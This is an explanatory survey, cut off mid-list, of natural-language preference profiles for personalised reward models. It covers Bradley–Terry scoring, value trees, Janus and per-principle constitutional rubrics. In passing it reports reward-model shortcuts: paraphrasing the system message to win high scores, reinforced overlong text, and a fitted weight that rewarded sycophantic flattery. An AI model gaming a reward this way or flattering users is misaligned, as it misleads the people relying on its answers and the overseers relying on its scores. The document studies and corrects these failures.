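# Natural-language preference profiles for reward models

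## Reward models and the place of a written profile in them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's response. The score is meant to predict how much people would prefer that response, and developers use it to train chatbots and to choose among possible answers. But people have different preferences, which a single score for everybody cannot reflect. A natural-language preference profile describes in ordinary words what a person or group values in a response. A reward model that takes this description as input along with the response can score the response for that person or group. Most earlier methods represented these preferences as a list of learned numbers. The main appeal of text is that people can read it, object to it and change it.

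### Preference pairs and scores

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries held with 21 language models. One person asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer.

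Developers collect data in this form because most people can compare two answers far more easily than they can write an ideal one. But a pair records a choice without the reason for it. The second answer fit the facts, since Zuma left office in 2018, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the record doesn't show which of these mattered. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) call this the problem of preference attribution. The same problem arises whenever anyone tries to put a person's preferences into words.

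To build a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer that outputs a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects that number to people's choices:

p(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A leads by one point, the probability is 73%, and if A leads by two, it is 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 7 means nothing by itself. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs. This loss is large when the model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one.

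The finished reward model then stands in for human judgement. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score if the language model drifts too far from its original version, because training also reinforces responses that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly. Liu and colleagues describe such responses as typically repetitive or overlong text that people dislike.

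In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (2025) points out that the generating model's weights never change. That makes the method convenient for personalisation, because one shared generator can write the candidates for everybody and a reward model for each user can choose among them, an option that *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes. But if all n candidates are long, a user who likes short answers still gets a long one, and a larger n raises the chance of finding a response that the reward model overrates.

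### What a single score cannot do

The formula above uses the same r for everyone. Suppose half the users prefer response A, which is about cats, and half prefer response B, which is about dogs. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of split as a test. Whichever response a model scores higher, it is right about only 50% of the users, and more data from the same population does not help.

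With a score difference of d, such a model's average loss on this pair is −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d). The loss is lowest at d = 0, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69. So the model learns a tie and predicts 50%, which correctly describes the population but doesn't help predict which response any one user prefers.

In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved the general result that a shared reward model that perfectly fits its data reproduces the vote share on each pair. If 70% of people chose A, the model predicts A with 70% probability for everyone, so the other 30% get the majority's ranking. They also showed that the pooled estimate is further from the minority's true preference than from the majority's, and that its distance from the minority's preference increases as the majority grows.

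A shared reward model can have high average accuracy and still do poorly on the pairs users disagree about. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, made a dataset in which simulated users agreed about the best and worst of four pets but disagreed about the middle two. A shared model reached 95% accuracy on all pairs but only 63% on the contested ones. In another dataset, where one kind of user valued helpfulness and the other honesty, they kept mainly the disputed pairs, and the shared model scored 49.8%.

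Better training of the same model would not fix this, because the choice is made before the user is known. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe this as a game in which a player picks A or B and only then learns which user will judge the pick. Suppose half the users choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose A 10% of the time. Either pick then matches the judge's choice half the time. If the player learns who the judge is before picking, the success rate rises to 90%. The gain depends entirely on disagreement between users. When everyone has the same preferences, knowing the judge adds nothing, and a model that adapts to each user may need more data to do as well as one that doesn't.

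### Adding the person

The remedy is a second input, z, which stands for the person. The score becomes r(response | z), and the formula keeps its shape:

p(A preferred to B | z) = σ(r(A | z) − r(B | z))

The model can now put A two points ahead for a cat lover and two points behind for a dog lover, which gives each person's actual choice a probability of 88%. This leaves open what z should be.

The simplest z is an identifier, such as a user number. Li and colleagues learn a set of values for each identifier, consisting of a part shared by all users and a personal offset. A new user has no offset, so the model uses only the shared part. Nam and colleagues add that many datasets contain no identifiers, partly for privacy reasons.

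Demographic facts such as age or political affiliation carry over to new people, but they describe a group. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* that these facts usually predict little about an individual's ratings, except in a survey of political opinions.

A user vector is a list of learned numbers that represents one person. Fitting a whole reward model to each user would take far more data than any user supplies, so user-vector methods share one model and give each user a position in a small common space, as the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains. Barreto and colleagues, for instance, first use many people's choices to learn a set of unnamed features of responses. They then freeze the features and fit only the weight of each feature for a new user, which takes just a few labelled pairs.

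The model's input can also include the person's past ratings or conversations, unsummarised. This preserves all the detail, but ordinary reward models aren't trained on such input. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that standard reward models were less accurate with a user's history in the prompt than without it. Nam and colleagues argue that even with training, the length of the input makes learning harder and increases the compute needed for each use.

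Finally, z can be a profile written by a person or by a summariser, a language model that turns someone's ratings or conversations into a description. A reward model that takes this text as z is a profile-conditioned reward model. One way to build such a model is to include the profile in the input during training and minimise the same loss as before, now −log σ(r(chosen | z) − r(rejected | z)). Another is to give a general-purpose language model the profile and both responses, without further training, and ask it to predict which response the person would pick. Ryan and colleagues tried their written personas both ways.

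These options can also be combined. Li and colleagues use learned numbers together with any text a user has supplied, reasoning that people leave many of their preferences unstated.

### Variational Preference Learning

Variational Preference Learning, which Poddar et al. introduced in 2024, compresses a few of a person's past choices into a user vector. It is the numeric method that researchers most often compare with text profiles, and Ryan et al. and Nam et al. both use it as a baseline.

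The method starts with a few labelled pairs from the same user, roughly what two to eight survey questions would yield. A pre-trained language model converts each prompt and response into numbers. A small network, the encoder, combines the two responses in each pair, and an attention layer then merges all the pairs. The output is a probability distribution over vectors, so it also represents uncertainty about the user. The method draws a vector z from this distribution, appends it to the numbers for a new response, and passes both to a network that outputs the score.

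Encoder and reward model learn together, by maximising

average of log p(the user's choice | A, B, z) − KL(q(z | past choices) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the Bradley–Terry fit, given z. In the second, q is the encoder's distribution for this user, p(z) is a standard distribution common to all users, and KL measures how far apart the two are. This term acts as a penalty on information, so moving q away from p(z) improves the objective only if it improves the predictions.

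The loss depends only on differences between scores, so scores of 100 and 50 fit a choice exactly as well as 50 and 0. As a result, the learned scores came out on very different scales for different users, which hampers later training on many users at once. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each raw score with the average probability that the user would prefer the response to others in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1. They also used the encoder's uncertainty to pick the most informative questions for a new user. In simulated robot tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many questions.

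The method clearly beat a shared model on simulated users with conflicting tastes. When its inventors plotted the vectors, the two kinds of user formed separate clusters. But a user could not interpret their own vector or tell which number to change to get shorter answers.

### Where the idea of using text came from

The proposal to condition reward models on language dates back to at least 2018. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out a research programme for learning what users want from their feedback, and suggested giving the reward function natural-language instructions as an input. Leike, Krueger and colleagues expected that people could give feedback more efficiently in words, that the model might generalise in ways humans find easier to predict, and that its workings might become easier to interpret. On interpretability, they warned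 that a reward model's internal representations will not correspond to short phrases by default, and that training them to do so could produce rationalisations. The instructions they envisaged described tasks, and they explicitly set aside the question of whose preferences a system should follow. A written preference profile extends their idea to that question.

Readable descriptions of people came from recommender systems. In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) proposed that a recommender should work solely from a text short and clear enough for the user to review and edit. In their example, an invented viewer has given low ratings to *The Hangover* and other films. The system generates a summary stating that the viewer dislikes romantic comedies. The viewer corrects it to say that they dislike drunken behaviour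 but welcome more refined romantic comedies. The recommender then removes *The Waterboy* from its list and adds *Roman Holiday*.

A longer profile can capture more of a person's taste, but it takes more work to check. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) reports that the performance of its recommender depends on what the profile contains. According to *SteerEval* (2026), most recommenders that use written profiles are roughly as accurate as older ones, and transparency is still the main reason to build them.

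### Four properties of a profile

A profile for an imaginary user might read, "Prefers short answers. Wants a source for every factual claim. Dislikes jokes." We can ask four separate questions about it.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand the profile. Someone who has never seen this user's data can read the three sentences and guess which of two responses the user would choose, but they could not do this from a user vector. A reader can understand the profile without knowing what the reward model does with it.

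Faithfulness is the degree to which the model responds to the profile's words as a human reader would expect. Suppose the people in the training data whose profiles mention jokes also happened to like long, formal replies. The model could learn to treat "Dislikes jokes" as a sign of that preference and score long replies higher for this user, despite the profile's first sentence. Its predictions might be good, but a reader of the profile would still misunderstand why a response scored well. One check is to reword the profile without changing its meaning and see whether the scores stay the same.

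Controllability is the degree to which editing a profile changes scores or responses in the intended direction and by the intended amount. Suppose a user replaces "short" with "detailed" in a profile, and the model previously gave a long answer an 18% chance of being preferred to a short one. If the chance rises to 19%, the direction is right but the edit has had almost no effect. If it rises to 70% but the model also starts to favour jokes, the edit has changed a preference the user didn't intend to change.

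Predictive fidelity is how well the profile predicts choices the person made that were not used to write it. If a summariser wrote the three sentences from ten of the user's choices, and a model that reads them gets 14 of 20 other choices right, the accuracy is 70%. Sorensen and colleagues use a finer measure that also takes the model's confidence into account. They measure how much the average loss on unseen ratings falls when the model gets the profile, compared with a model trained without any information about the person. In the example of cats and dogs, a profile that lets the model give every correct choice a probability of 88% reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.13. The loss will hardly fall if the three sentences leave out what this user cares about most, even if the profile is readable and the model follows it exactly.

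## Writing preferences as a tree of values

Preferences about responses range from broad matters, such as style, to details, such as whether code has comments. One way to write profiles that cover this range is to arrange values in a tree, with a few general headings at the top, narrower headings below them, and specific values at the ends. A profile then combines values from different branches.

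Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, built such a tree and used it to produce almost 200,000 written profiles. They put each profile in a system message, a text placed before the user's request that sets out how a chatbot should respond. Developers had typically trained open models with a generic message such as "You are a helpful assistant". In early experiments, these models, unlike commercial ones, failed to adapt to a description of a particular user. Lee and colleagues trained a model, Janus, on many different descriptions, hoping it would learn to follow new ones without retraining.

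### From four dimensions to a paragraph

The top of the tree has four dimensions: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. Under these, Lee and colleagues defined 18 subdimensions and wrote 107 values by hand. Style divides into formality, clarity, conciseness, vividness, format and tone. Background knowledge has five levels, from basic to expert. Tone accounts for 45 of the 107 values, many of them personality traits such as "Self-pitying" and "Touchy", while morality has only two.

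These 107 values served only as examples. The next step was to collect 65,653 requests from existing datasets, leaving out those that already stated a preference. For each request, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo received a set of hand-written values and had to write a new set that suited the request. The new set had to include one value under each of the four dimensions, each described in at most two sentences. GPT-4 Turbo did this three times per request. The prompt listed some subdimensions followed by "etc.", and the model invented many more. The expanded tree has 6,027 subdimensions and 797,904 values.

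GPT-4 Turbo then merged each set of values into a system message of about one paragraph, with instructions not to use bullet points or add anything that wasn't in the values. This produced 196,956 different messages, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a response for each. The requests, messages and responses make up the Multifaceted Collection.

There are about four different values per message, so hardly any value occurs twice. GPT-4 Turbo wrote almost every value for a single request. It also misfiled some, placing "Intermediate php knowledge" and "Familiar with basic organic chemistry" under the expert level.

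Lee and colleagues illustrate the process with a user who wants a Python function that takes two strings and shows which is longer. The four values are:

- Style → format → code-centric
- Background knowledge → intermediate → understands basic programming concepts
- Informativeness → creativity → provides variations
- Harmlessness → morality → ensures code ethics

The finished message describes the model as "an adept Python mentor" who goes straight to code, remembers that the audience knows the basics, presents several ways to solve a problem and teaches according to a code of ethics. The response starts with a short function that compares the lengths of the two strings, then gives a longer version that returns a sentence, such as "The first string is longer."

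This response reflects the first three values. The fourth doesn't affect it, since comparing two strings raises no ethical question. Lee and colleagues required every message to contain a harmlessness value as a safeguard. As a result, the collection has no users who are indifferent to any of the four dimensions.

The tree is used only to generate varied training data. Janus receives the profile as a paragraph of plain text, along with the request, and no labels show that "code-centric" belongs to format or that format belongs to style. A user who wants something different has to rewrite the paragraph and can't select a broader or narrower preference from the tree.

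There is little evidence that the hierarchy itself improves the data. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write preferences freely and compared ten samples with the originals by reading them. The free versions were sometimes more specific to the topic, but some were irrelevant to the purpose of the request, such as a preference for nutritional benefits in a maths problem about apples, and others gave away the solution to a coding problem. They credit the hand-written examples as well as the four dimensions with avoiding these problems in the originals. They did not train a model on the free versions to see whether the difference matters.

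### What the written values added to training

Janus started as Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Lee and colleagues trained four versions of Janus to find out which part of the data helped. They tested each version on Multifaceted Bench, a set of 921 new combinations of request and system message. GPT-4 Turbo scored the responses from 1 to 5 on how well they met the values in the system message. They also measured general helpfulness with MT-Bench, a standard test scored from 0 to 10.

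| System message in training | Responses in training | Multifaceted Bench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Generally helpful | 3.88 | 7.41 |
| Default message | Generally helpful | 3.87 | 7.53 |
| None | Written for specific values | 4.01 | 7.61 |
| Value descriptions | Written for specific values | 4.17 | 7.74 |

Compared with the default message and generally helpful responses, value-specific responses raised the score by 0.14 without any written values in the training data. Adding descriptions of the values raised it by another 0.16, about half of the total improvement. It makes sense that the descriptions help, because without them the model trains on three different responses to one request with no explanation of why they differ, just as a reward model learns from choices without reasons.

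The number of profiles mattered less. A version of Janus trained on one message per request, which is a third of the data, scored 4.14, only 0.03 below the full version.

Janus's score fell only slightly when Lee and colleagues withheld the system messages during testing, even though the scoring criteria still came from those messages. A model that hasn't seen a user's preferences should do much worse at meeting them. One likely reason for the small drop is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote the values to suit each request, so a good general answer already met many of them. A score of 4.17 is therefore weak evidence of controllability.

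A more direct test is whether the response changes when the message does. For each request, the researchers measured how much wording Janus's responses to the three messages shared. The overlap was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.26 for an instruction-following version of Mistral 7B and 0.28 for GPT-4 Turbo. Janus's responses varied more, but this measure can't show whether they varied in the way the messages required.

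Students at Korean universities also compared Janus's responses with those of three other models, making 315 comparisons for each model. They read a request, its system message, the scoring criteria and a reference answer, then decided whether one response was better, both were good or both were poor. They preferred Janus's response or judged both good in 75.2% of comparisons with the instruction-following Mistral model, 72.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.4% with an older version of GPT-4. Because these figures include ties, the last one doesn't show that Janus beat GPT-4 more often than it lost.

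The students judged responses on behalf of imaginary users, so they could tell only whether a response fit a user's description. The experiment provides no evidence about predictive fidelity, because there were no real people to check the descriptions against.

### A reward model that reads the message

Lee and colleagues also trained a profile-conditioned reward model on 66,000 preference pairs, which they made without asking anyone to choose between responses. For each request, they selected one of the three system messages. They labeled the response GPT-4 Turbo had written for that message as preferred, and a response written for one of the other two as rejected. Both responses might answer the request equally well, so the reward model has to compare them with the message to tell which one is preferred.

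When the researchers used the model in reinforcement learning, they found that it had learned a shortcut of giving high scores to responses that paraphrased the system message. If the message called for a patient teacher who uses simple examples, a response could get a high score by announcing that it would be patient and use simple examples. This is a failure of faithfulness, because no human reader would take the message as a request to repeat it. A second round of training, on pairs from three public datasets about general helpfulness, prevented the problem.

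To test the finished reward model, the researchers used best-of-n sampling with 64 candidates. The version of Janus with one message per request improved from 4.14 to 4.28. A stronger version, also trained on the preference pairs, improved from 4.24 to 4.31. One reward model could thus serve many profiles, including ones that weren't in its training data. But the researchers didn't compare it with a reward model that ignores the message, so some of the gain may come from picking responses that are better for everyone.

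### Invented preferences and the same model as judge

GPT-4 Turbo generated the values, messages and training responses, wrote the reference answers and scoring criteria for the test, and scored the results. A high score could therefore mean that Janus serves different users well, or that it has learned to write like GPT-4 Turbo. Janus's responses were longer on average than GPT-4 Turbo's and closely matched the reference answers in length. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the training data.

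However, the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, scored Meta's LLaMA 3 70B Instruct at 4.39 and itself at 4.35, so it did not simply favour its own writing. The students' comparisons are a partly separate check, but the reference answers and criteria they saw also came from GPT-4 Turbo.

Those reference answers often didn't fit the system message, which is the error that matters most here. Students who reviewed the test judged 70% of the answers good and 6.3% poor, and found that the other 23.7% fit the request but not the system message. The judge still received each one as an example of an answer that deserves full marks. The researchers removed only 24 of the original 945 items, so most of the mismatched answers stayed in.

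The values have a similar weakness. GPT-4 Turbo invented them in response to a prompt asking for preferences that were "creative and human-like", so the collection doesn't show how common any value is among real users or which values tend to occur together in one person. A real user might have a single preference, such as short answers, but this scheme always supplies four. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people could not review the whole dataset. They had a small language model rate 20,000 of the messages, and 68.8% scored at least 4 out of 5 for relevance and specificity.

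These results date from 2024, and the models compared are far behind current ones, so their ranking matters little now. The method of building the data is still of interest, as is the question of where a tree's values should come from. Researchers have since built trees from real conversations and posts. VALUEFLOW, a system for setting how strongly each value counts, also uses a hierarchy.

### Building the tree from the bottom up

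One can collect many specific values first and group them under general headings afterwards. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study by Anthropic, identified 3,307 different values in its chatbot Claude's side of real conversations and grouped them into 266 clusters, then 26, then five broad categories: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. The hierarchy is meant to avoid both a handful of generic categories, which would lose the context in which a value appears, and a list of thousands, which would be too fragmented to understand.

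Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, applied the same method to people's decisions. They started with 5,728 dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit, each with two options and their benefits and drawbacks. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, named the main value behind each option in one to four words. For someone deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, the values were fulfilment and stability. Two of the researchers checked 800 of these labels, and 92% were accepted by both. After this step there were 2,288 different values.

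The number of groups at each level follows from a formula that shrinks every level by the same factor:

n(level) / n(level below) = (n(top) / n(bottom))^(1/(L − 1))

Here L is the number of levels. With four levels, 2,288 values at the bottom and four at the top, the factor is the cube root of 4/2,288, or about 0.12. This gives roughly 276, 33 and 4 groups. At each level, a language model converts the names into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. The standard k-means algorithm then groups names whose numbers are close together, and GPT-4o names each group. The researchers then corrected unclear names by hand and merged groups with nearly identical names, leaving 175, 33 and 4 groups.

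In one branch of the tree, "Perseverance in Love" belongs to "Loyalty in Relationship", which belongs to "Commitment", which belongs to the top-level value "Benevolence & Connection". The other three top-level values are "Security & Stability", "Achievement & Impact" and "Exploration & Growth". All four correspond closely to the broadest categories in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The method didn't use that theory, so the match is some evidence that the groups aren't accidents of the algorithm.

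To check the result, two of the researchers independently assigned 458 of the bottom-level values to one of the four top-level ones. They agreed on 423, and the tree matched their shared answer for 96.7% of those, or about 409 values (89% of the whole sample). The check covers only which top-level value each bottom-level value falls under, so "Perseverance in Love" would still have counted as correct if the algorithm had put it in the wrong middle group but the right branch.

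Janus's tree came with no comparable human check of where values belong. But a bottom-up tree also has gaps, because it can only contain what is in its source material. People who ask Reddit whether to leave a job don't mention bullet points, so Chen and colleagues' tree has no branch for format. Janus's tree has an elaborate branch for format but nothing about whether a user puts security before growth. A chatbot that both explains code and gives career advice would need both kinds of value. Language models influenced the bottom-up tree too, since GPT-4o extracted the values and named the groups.

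### A fixed list of 90 dimensions

AlignX, a 2025 dataset of preferences from Reddit users, describes everyone on the same 90 predefined dimensions. Each person's preferences are a list of 90 numbers. Each number has a defined meaning, unlike those in a user vector, so someone can translate the list into words.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UserLM-R1*, did so for 90,000 users to create realistic simulated customers for training and testing AI agents. They turned each vector into a narrative description, then had a language model write out the person's background, personality, manner of speaking and circumstances. People verified the output. The finished text reads like a description of an individual, but it contains details that the 90 numbers don't determine. A reader can't tell from the text alone which statements come from the person's data and which the language model added.

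A fixed list makes people easy to compare. Researchers can count how many users share a preference, which is nearly impossible in the Multifaceted Collection because almost every value there is unique. But a fixed list can't represent a preference outside its 90 dimensions. If none of them covers code comments, two programmers who disagree only about comments get the same vector.

A hierarchy is a compromise between these two. Its general headings help the person building it notice missing areas, and its lower levels have room for specific wishes. It also lets people choose how much detail to use. Chen and colleagues used the level with 33 values to map which values clash in each forum, because it kept useful distinctions and was small enough to read. To measure the preferences of language models, they used only the top four values, because the finer ones occurred too rarely to compare reliably.

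### When values conflict

A tree shows which values are similar, but not which of two values should take priority when a response can't satisfy both. Janus's scheme avoids some direct contradictions by allowing only one value per dimension in each message. "Concise" and "Verbose" both belong to style, so they never appear together. But a style value favoring brevity can appear alongside an informativeness value favoring comprehensive detail, and the message doesn't have to give either one priority. GPT-4 Turbo resolved such conflicts when it wrote the training responses, and Janus learned to resolve them the same way for everyone.

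Such conflicts are common in real decisions. In three of the four forums that Chen and colleagues studied, security clashed most often with respect or connection. In the career forum, the most common clash was between stability and growth. Values that seem closely related also conflict. Security against stability was the fourth most common clash in the women's advice forum, but the two share a top-level branch, so a profile that stops at "Security & Stability" can't express a preference between them. The analysis also simplifies these decisions by assigning one value to each option, when a real option may serve several.

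If the profile doesn't settle a conflict between values, the model's own leanings may. Chen and colleagues gave the dilemmas to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash without a user profile, and recorded how often each top-level value won against the others. For all three models, "Benevolence & Connection" won least often. Its average win rate was 12 to 20 percentage points lower than that of "Exploration & Growth". A user who lists both values without ranking them could therefore get advice that favours growth.

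One alternative is to organise values by how they compete. In a follow-up to its taxonomy, Anthropic merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339 and looked at how they occurred in 309,815 conversations. It then placed groups of values at opposite ends of axes, one of which runs from warmth to rigour. The more Claude expresses values from one end in a conversation, the less it tends to express values from the other, though the two can still occur together. An axis shows this trade-off, whereas a tree would just show two separate branches.

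*MAPES* (2026) deals with conflicts between values at the level of preference pairs. It uses a dataset in which each response is rated for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. For every pair, the method subtracts the rejected response's rating on each value from the chosen one's and assigns the pair to the value with the largest positive difference. It then trains a separate expert model for each value. If the chosen response is two points more honest and one point less helpful, the pair goes to the honesty expert as a clear example of honesty. The assignment ignores the lost point of helpfulness, but a profile of the person who chose that response would need to record their willingness to give it up.

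Training a model on one value can change how well it follows others, even when a tree puts them on separate branches. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained a model to follow one value and then measured how its adherence to many others changed. They computed tables of how well training on one value transfers to another for four base models and two training methods. A tree doesn't record these effects, so a developer who trains a model on values from one branch has to measure the effect on the other branches or predict it some other way.

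## Scoring a response against each written principle

A profile written as a paragraph leaves the model to decide what happens when two values conflict. An alternative is to treat each written principle as a separate question, score the response on every one, and add up the scores using weights that belong to the person:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … = Σ w_k · s_k

Here s_k is the response's score on principle k, usually assigned by a language model acting as a judge, and w_k is how much that principle matters to the user. R then replaces r in the Bradley–Terry formula. Only the weights depend on the user, so the judge needs to score each response just once, however many users there are.

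### Two users, two rankings

Suppose a judge scores two answers from 0 to 3 on three principles. Ana cares most about brevity and Ben about sources.

| Principle | Answer A | Answer B | Ana's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is short | 3 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Gives sources | 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Contains no jokes | 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For Ana, A scores 3.0 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 3.7 and B scores 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.5. A's 1.2-point lead gives it a 77% chance of being her choice. For Ben, A scores 2.3 and B scores 3.9, so B has an 83% chance.

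The sum also shows how much each principle contributes to the result. Brevity adds 2.0 points to A's lead for Ana, while sources subtract 0.6 and jokes 0.2. A model that reads the whole profile at once outputs only the total. But the weights don't show how short Ana's answers will become if she doubles the weight on brevity, which depends on how strengths are calibrated.

### Where the sum goes wrong

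When principles overlap, the quality they share is counted more than once. Suppose Ben's list also includes "gets to the point", and the judge gives it the same scores as "is short". Adding this principle with a weight of 0.3 cuts B's lead from 1.6 to 1.0. With three such paraphrases, A leads by 0.2, although Ben's tastes haven't changed.

A fixed sum also can't express a preference that depends on context. Suppose Ana enjoys a joke in a short answer but finds one irritating in a long answer. A joke changes the third score by the same amount in both, so no weight can make it raise R for the short answer and lower R for the long one. Ben might want sources only for medical questions, but with his weight of 1.0, a poem also scores lower for having none.

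One approach is to let the weight on each score depend on the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* with ArmoRM, a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 8B. ArmoRM predicts ratings for 19 fixed attributes, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and code readability, which come from eight existing datasets. A small network called a gate then takes the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. Safety can count heavily for a prompt that invites dangerous answers and hardly at all for a maths problem.

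Most of the attributes in ArmoRM were highly correlated with verbosity, so any mixture of them would have favoured long answers. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each attribute, chosen so that the result was uncorrelated with verbosity. They deliberately kept some overlapping attributes, such as helpfulness ratings from two datasets, because different judges had applied different criteria.

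ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, an early test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for a conventional Llama 3 model of the same size and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters. But it takes no information about the user, so it would rank responses the same way for Ana and Ben. A gate that doesn't take the response as input, like ArmoRM's, could learn Ben's rule about medical questions but not Ana's about jokes in long answers. Adding an attribute also requires new ratings, whereas a language-model judge can score a response against a principle that someone has just written.

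Such a judge can misread the principle. An error of one point on a principle with weight w changes R by w, so raising the weight also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *From Constitutions to Control* with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Under their first version of the principle, the judge looked for features such as praise, but praise may be deserved. In the revised version, the judge removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a fresh answer from the same model, and scores how much the verdict changes. If a model gives a poem five points when the user loves it and three when the user expresses no opinion, the difference is evidence of sycophancy.

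### From a constitution to 89 reward components

Gaebler and colleagues used per-principle scoring on a much larger scale. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write 329 items from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, a long document about how the chatbot should behave. Each item has a definition, a quotation from the constitution, a scale that describes every level, and notes for the judge. One item concerns users who argue cleverly for breaking an absolute prohibition. A response gets 0 if it holds firm, 1 if it wavers (by suggesting "just this once", for example), and 2 if it breaks the prohibition or comes close.

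Each item had to measure a single behaviour, and a higher score always had to mean more of it. The researchers therefore split political balance into two items, one for how fully a response develops left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments. A single balance score could not distinguish a response that argues both sides well from one that argues neither. The items also had to include instructions for scoring responses where a behaviour doesn't arise, so that a factual answer isn't marked down for offering no criticism. A language model then repeatedly scored a fixed set of responses, and AI editors rewrote the items that it scored inconsistently or misapplied.

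Many items rarely apply to a given set of prompts. The researchers kept 89 items whose scores varied enough to be informative or whose weights they planned to change.

To find starting weights, they used three open models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored a pool of candidate responses on the 89 items. It then read the full constitution and picked the best response in the pool, then the best of the rest, until it had ranked them all. The researchers chose the weights that made these rankings most likely under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings:

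p(y is picked next) = exp(R(y)) / Σ exp(R(y′)), summed over the responses still in the pool

If three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top one has a 67% chance of being picked first. The middle one then has a 73% chance of being picked over the last, so the probability of this full ranking is about 49%. The fitted weights reflect how a language model applies the constitution, and no user's preferences went into them.

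### What changed when the weights changed

The researchers next changed a few of the weights by hand. For each prompt, they selected the candidate response with the highest R, then fine-tuned the model on the selected responses. The prompts and candidates stayed the same, so differences between the trained models came from the weights.

For political lean, they changed the reward to

R′ = R + (β/2) · σ · (s_right − s_left)

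where σ is the standard deviation of R among the candidates. Raising β moved the answers of all three models towards conservative positions. It did so even on seven groups of topics, including abortion and guns, that the training data left out. Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the range that the researchers found among existing models.

They also raised the weights of four helpfulness items and tested the models on requests where the more helpful answer tends to be less safe. The models became more helpful and more harmful. A developer can use these weights to choose a balance between helpfulness and safety, but can't use them to remove the trade-off.

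The two adjustments were largely independent. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, although increasing the weight on helpfulness made some of the most conservative models more liberal, especially versions of Gemma. This is good evidence that the tested behaviours can be controlled, but the researchers adjusted only eight of the 89 items.

Because the weights were readable, the researchers could also see that Gemma's fitted weight for sycophancy was positive. Flattering the user therefore raised its reward, even though the constitution discourages this. To correct the mistake, they penalised both sycophancy and the opposite fault of disagreeing just to seem independent. They measured how much a model's rating of a text changed depending on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. The difference shrank substantially in all three models but didn't disappear,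 partly because the judge's scores were imprecise.

Another experiment tested how the method handles preferences that the items can't describe. The researchers took preference pairs about job recommendations and flipped a growing share of them to favour gender stereotypes. Models trained with conventional reward models picked up the bias and carried it over to film recommendations, while models trained with the item-based reward changed little. The items can record that a response treats men and women differently, but not which stereotype it follows. This limitation protects against biased data, but it could make a personal profile less accurate at predicting someone's preferences, because a preference missing from the list can affect R only if it correlates with something on the list.

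The researchers always selected from fixed pools of candidates, so it is unclear how well such a reward would work in reinforcement learning, where a model can find responses that the judge overrates. Each set of weights also required its own fine-tuned model. Best-of-n sampling would avoid this, because the same scored candidates could be ranked using each user's weights.

### Recovering principles from preference pairs

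Most people have no constitution to start from. Some methods discover the dimensions of preference from choice data, and Inverse Constitutional AI looks for principles in words. In ordinary constitutional AI, a language model uses written principles to judge responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed this. They start with the judgements and look for a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of them as possible. Their method has five steps:

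1. A language model looks at one preference pair at a time and proposes short rules that might explain the choice. One prompt is neutral and another asks for rules that select bad responses, since a single prompt tended to miss one kind or the other.
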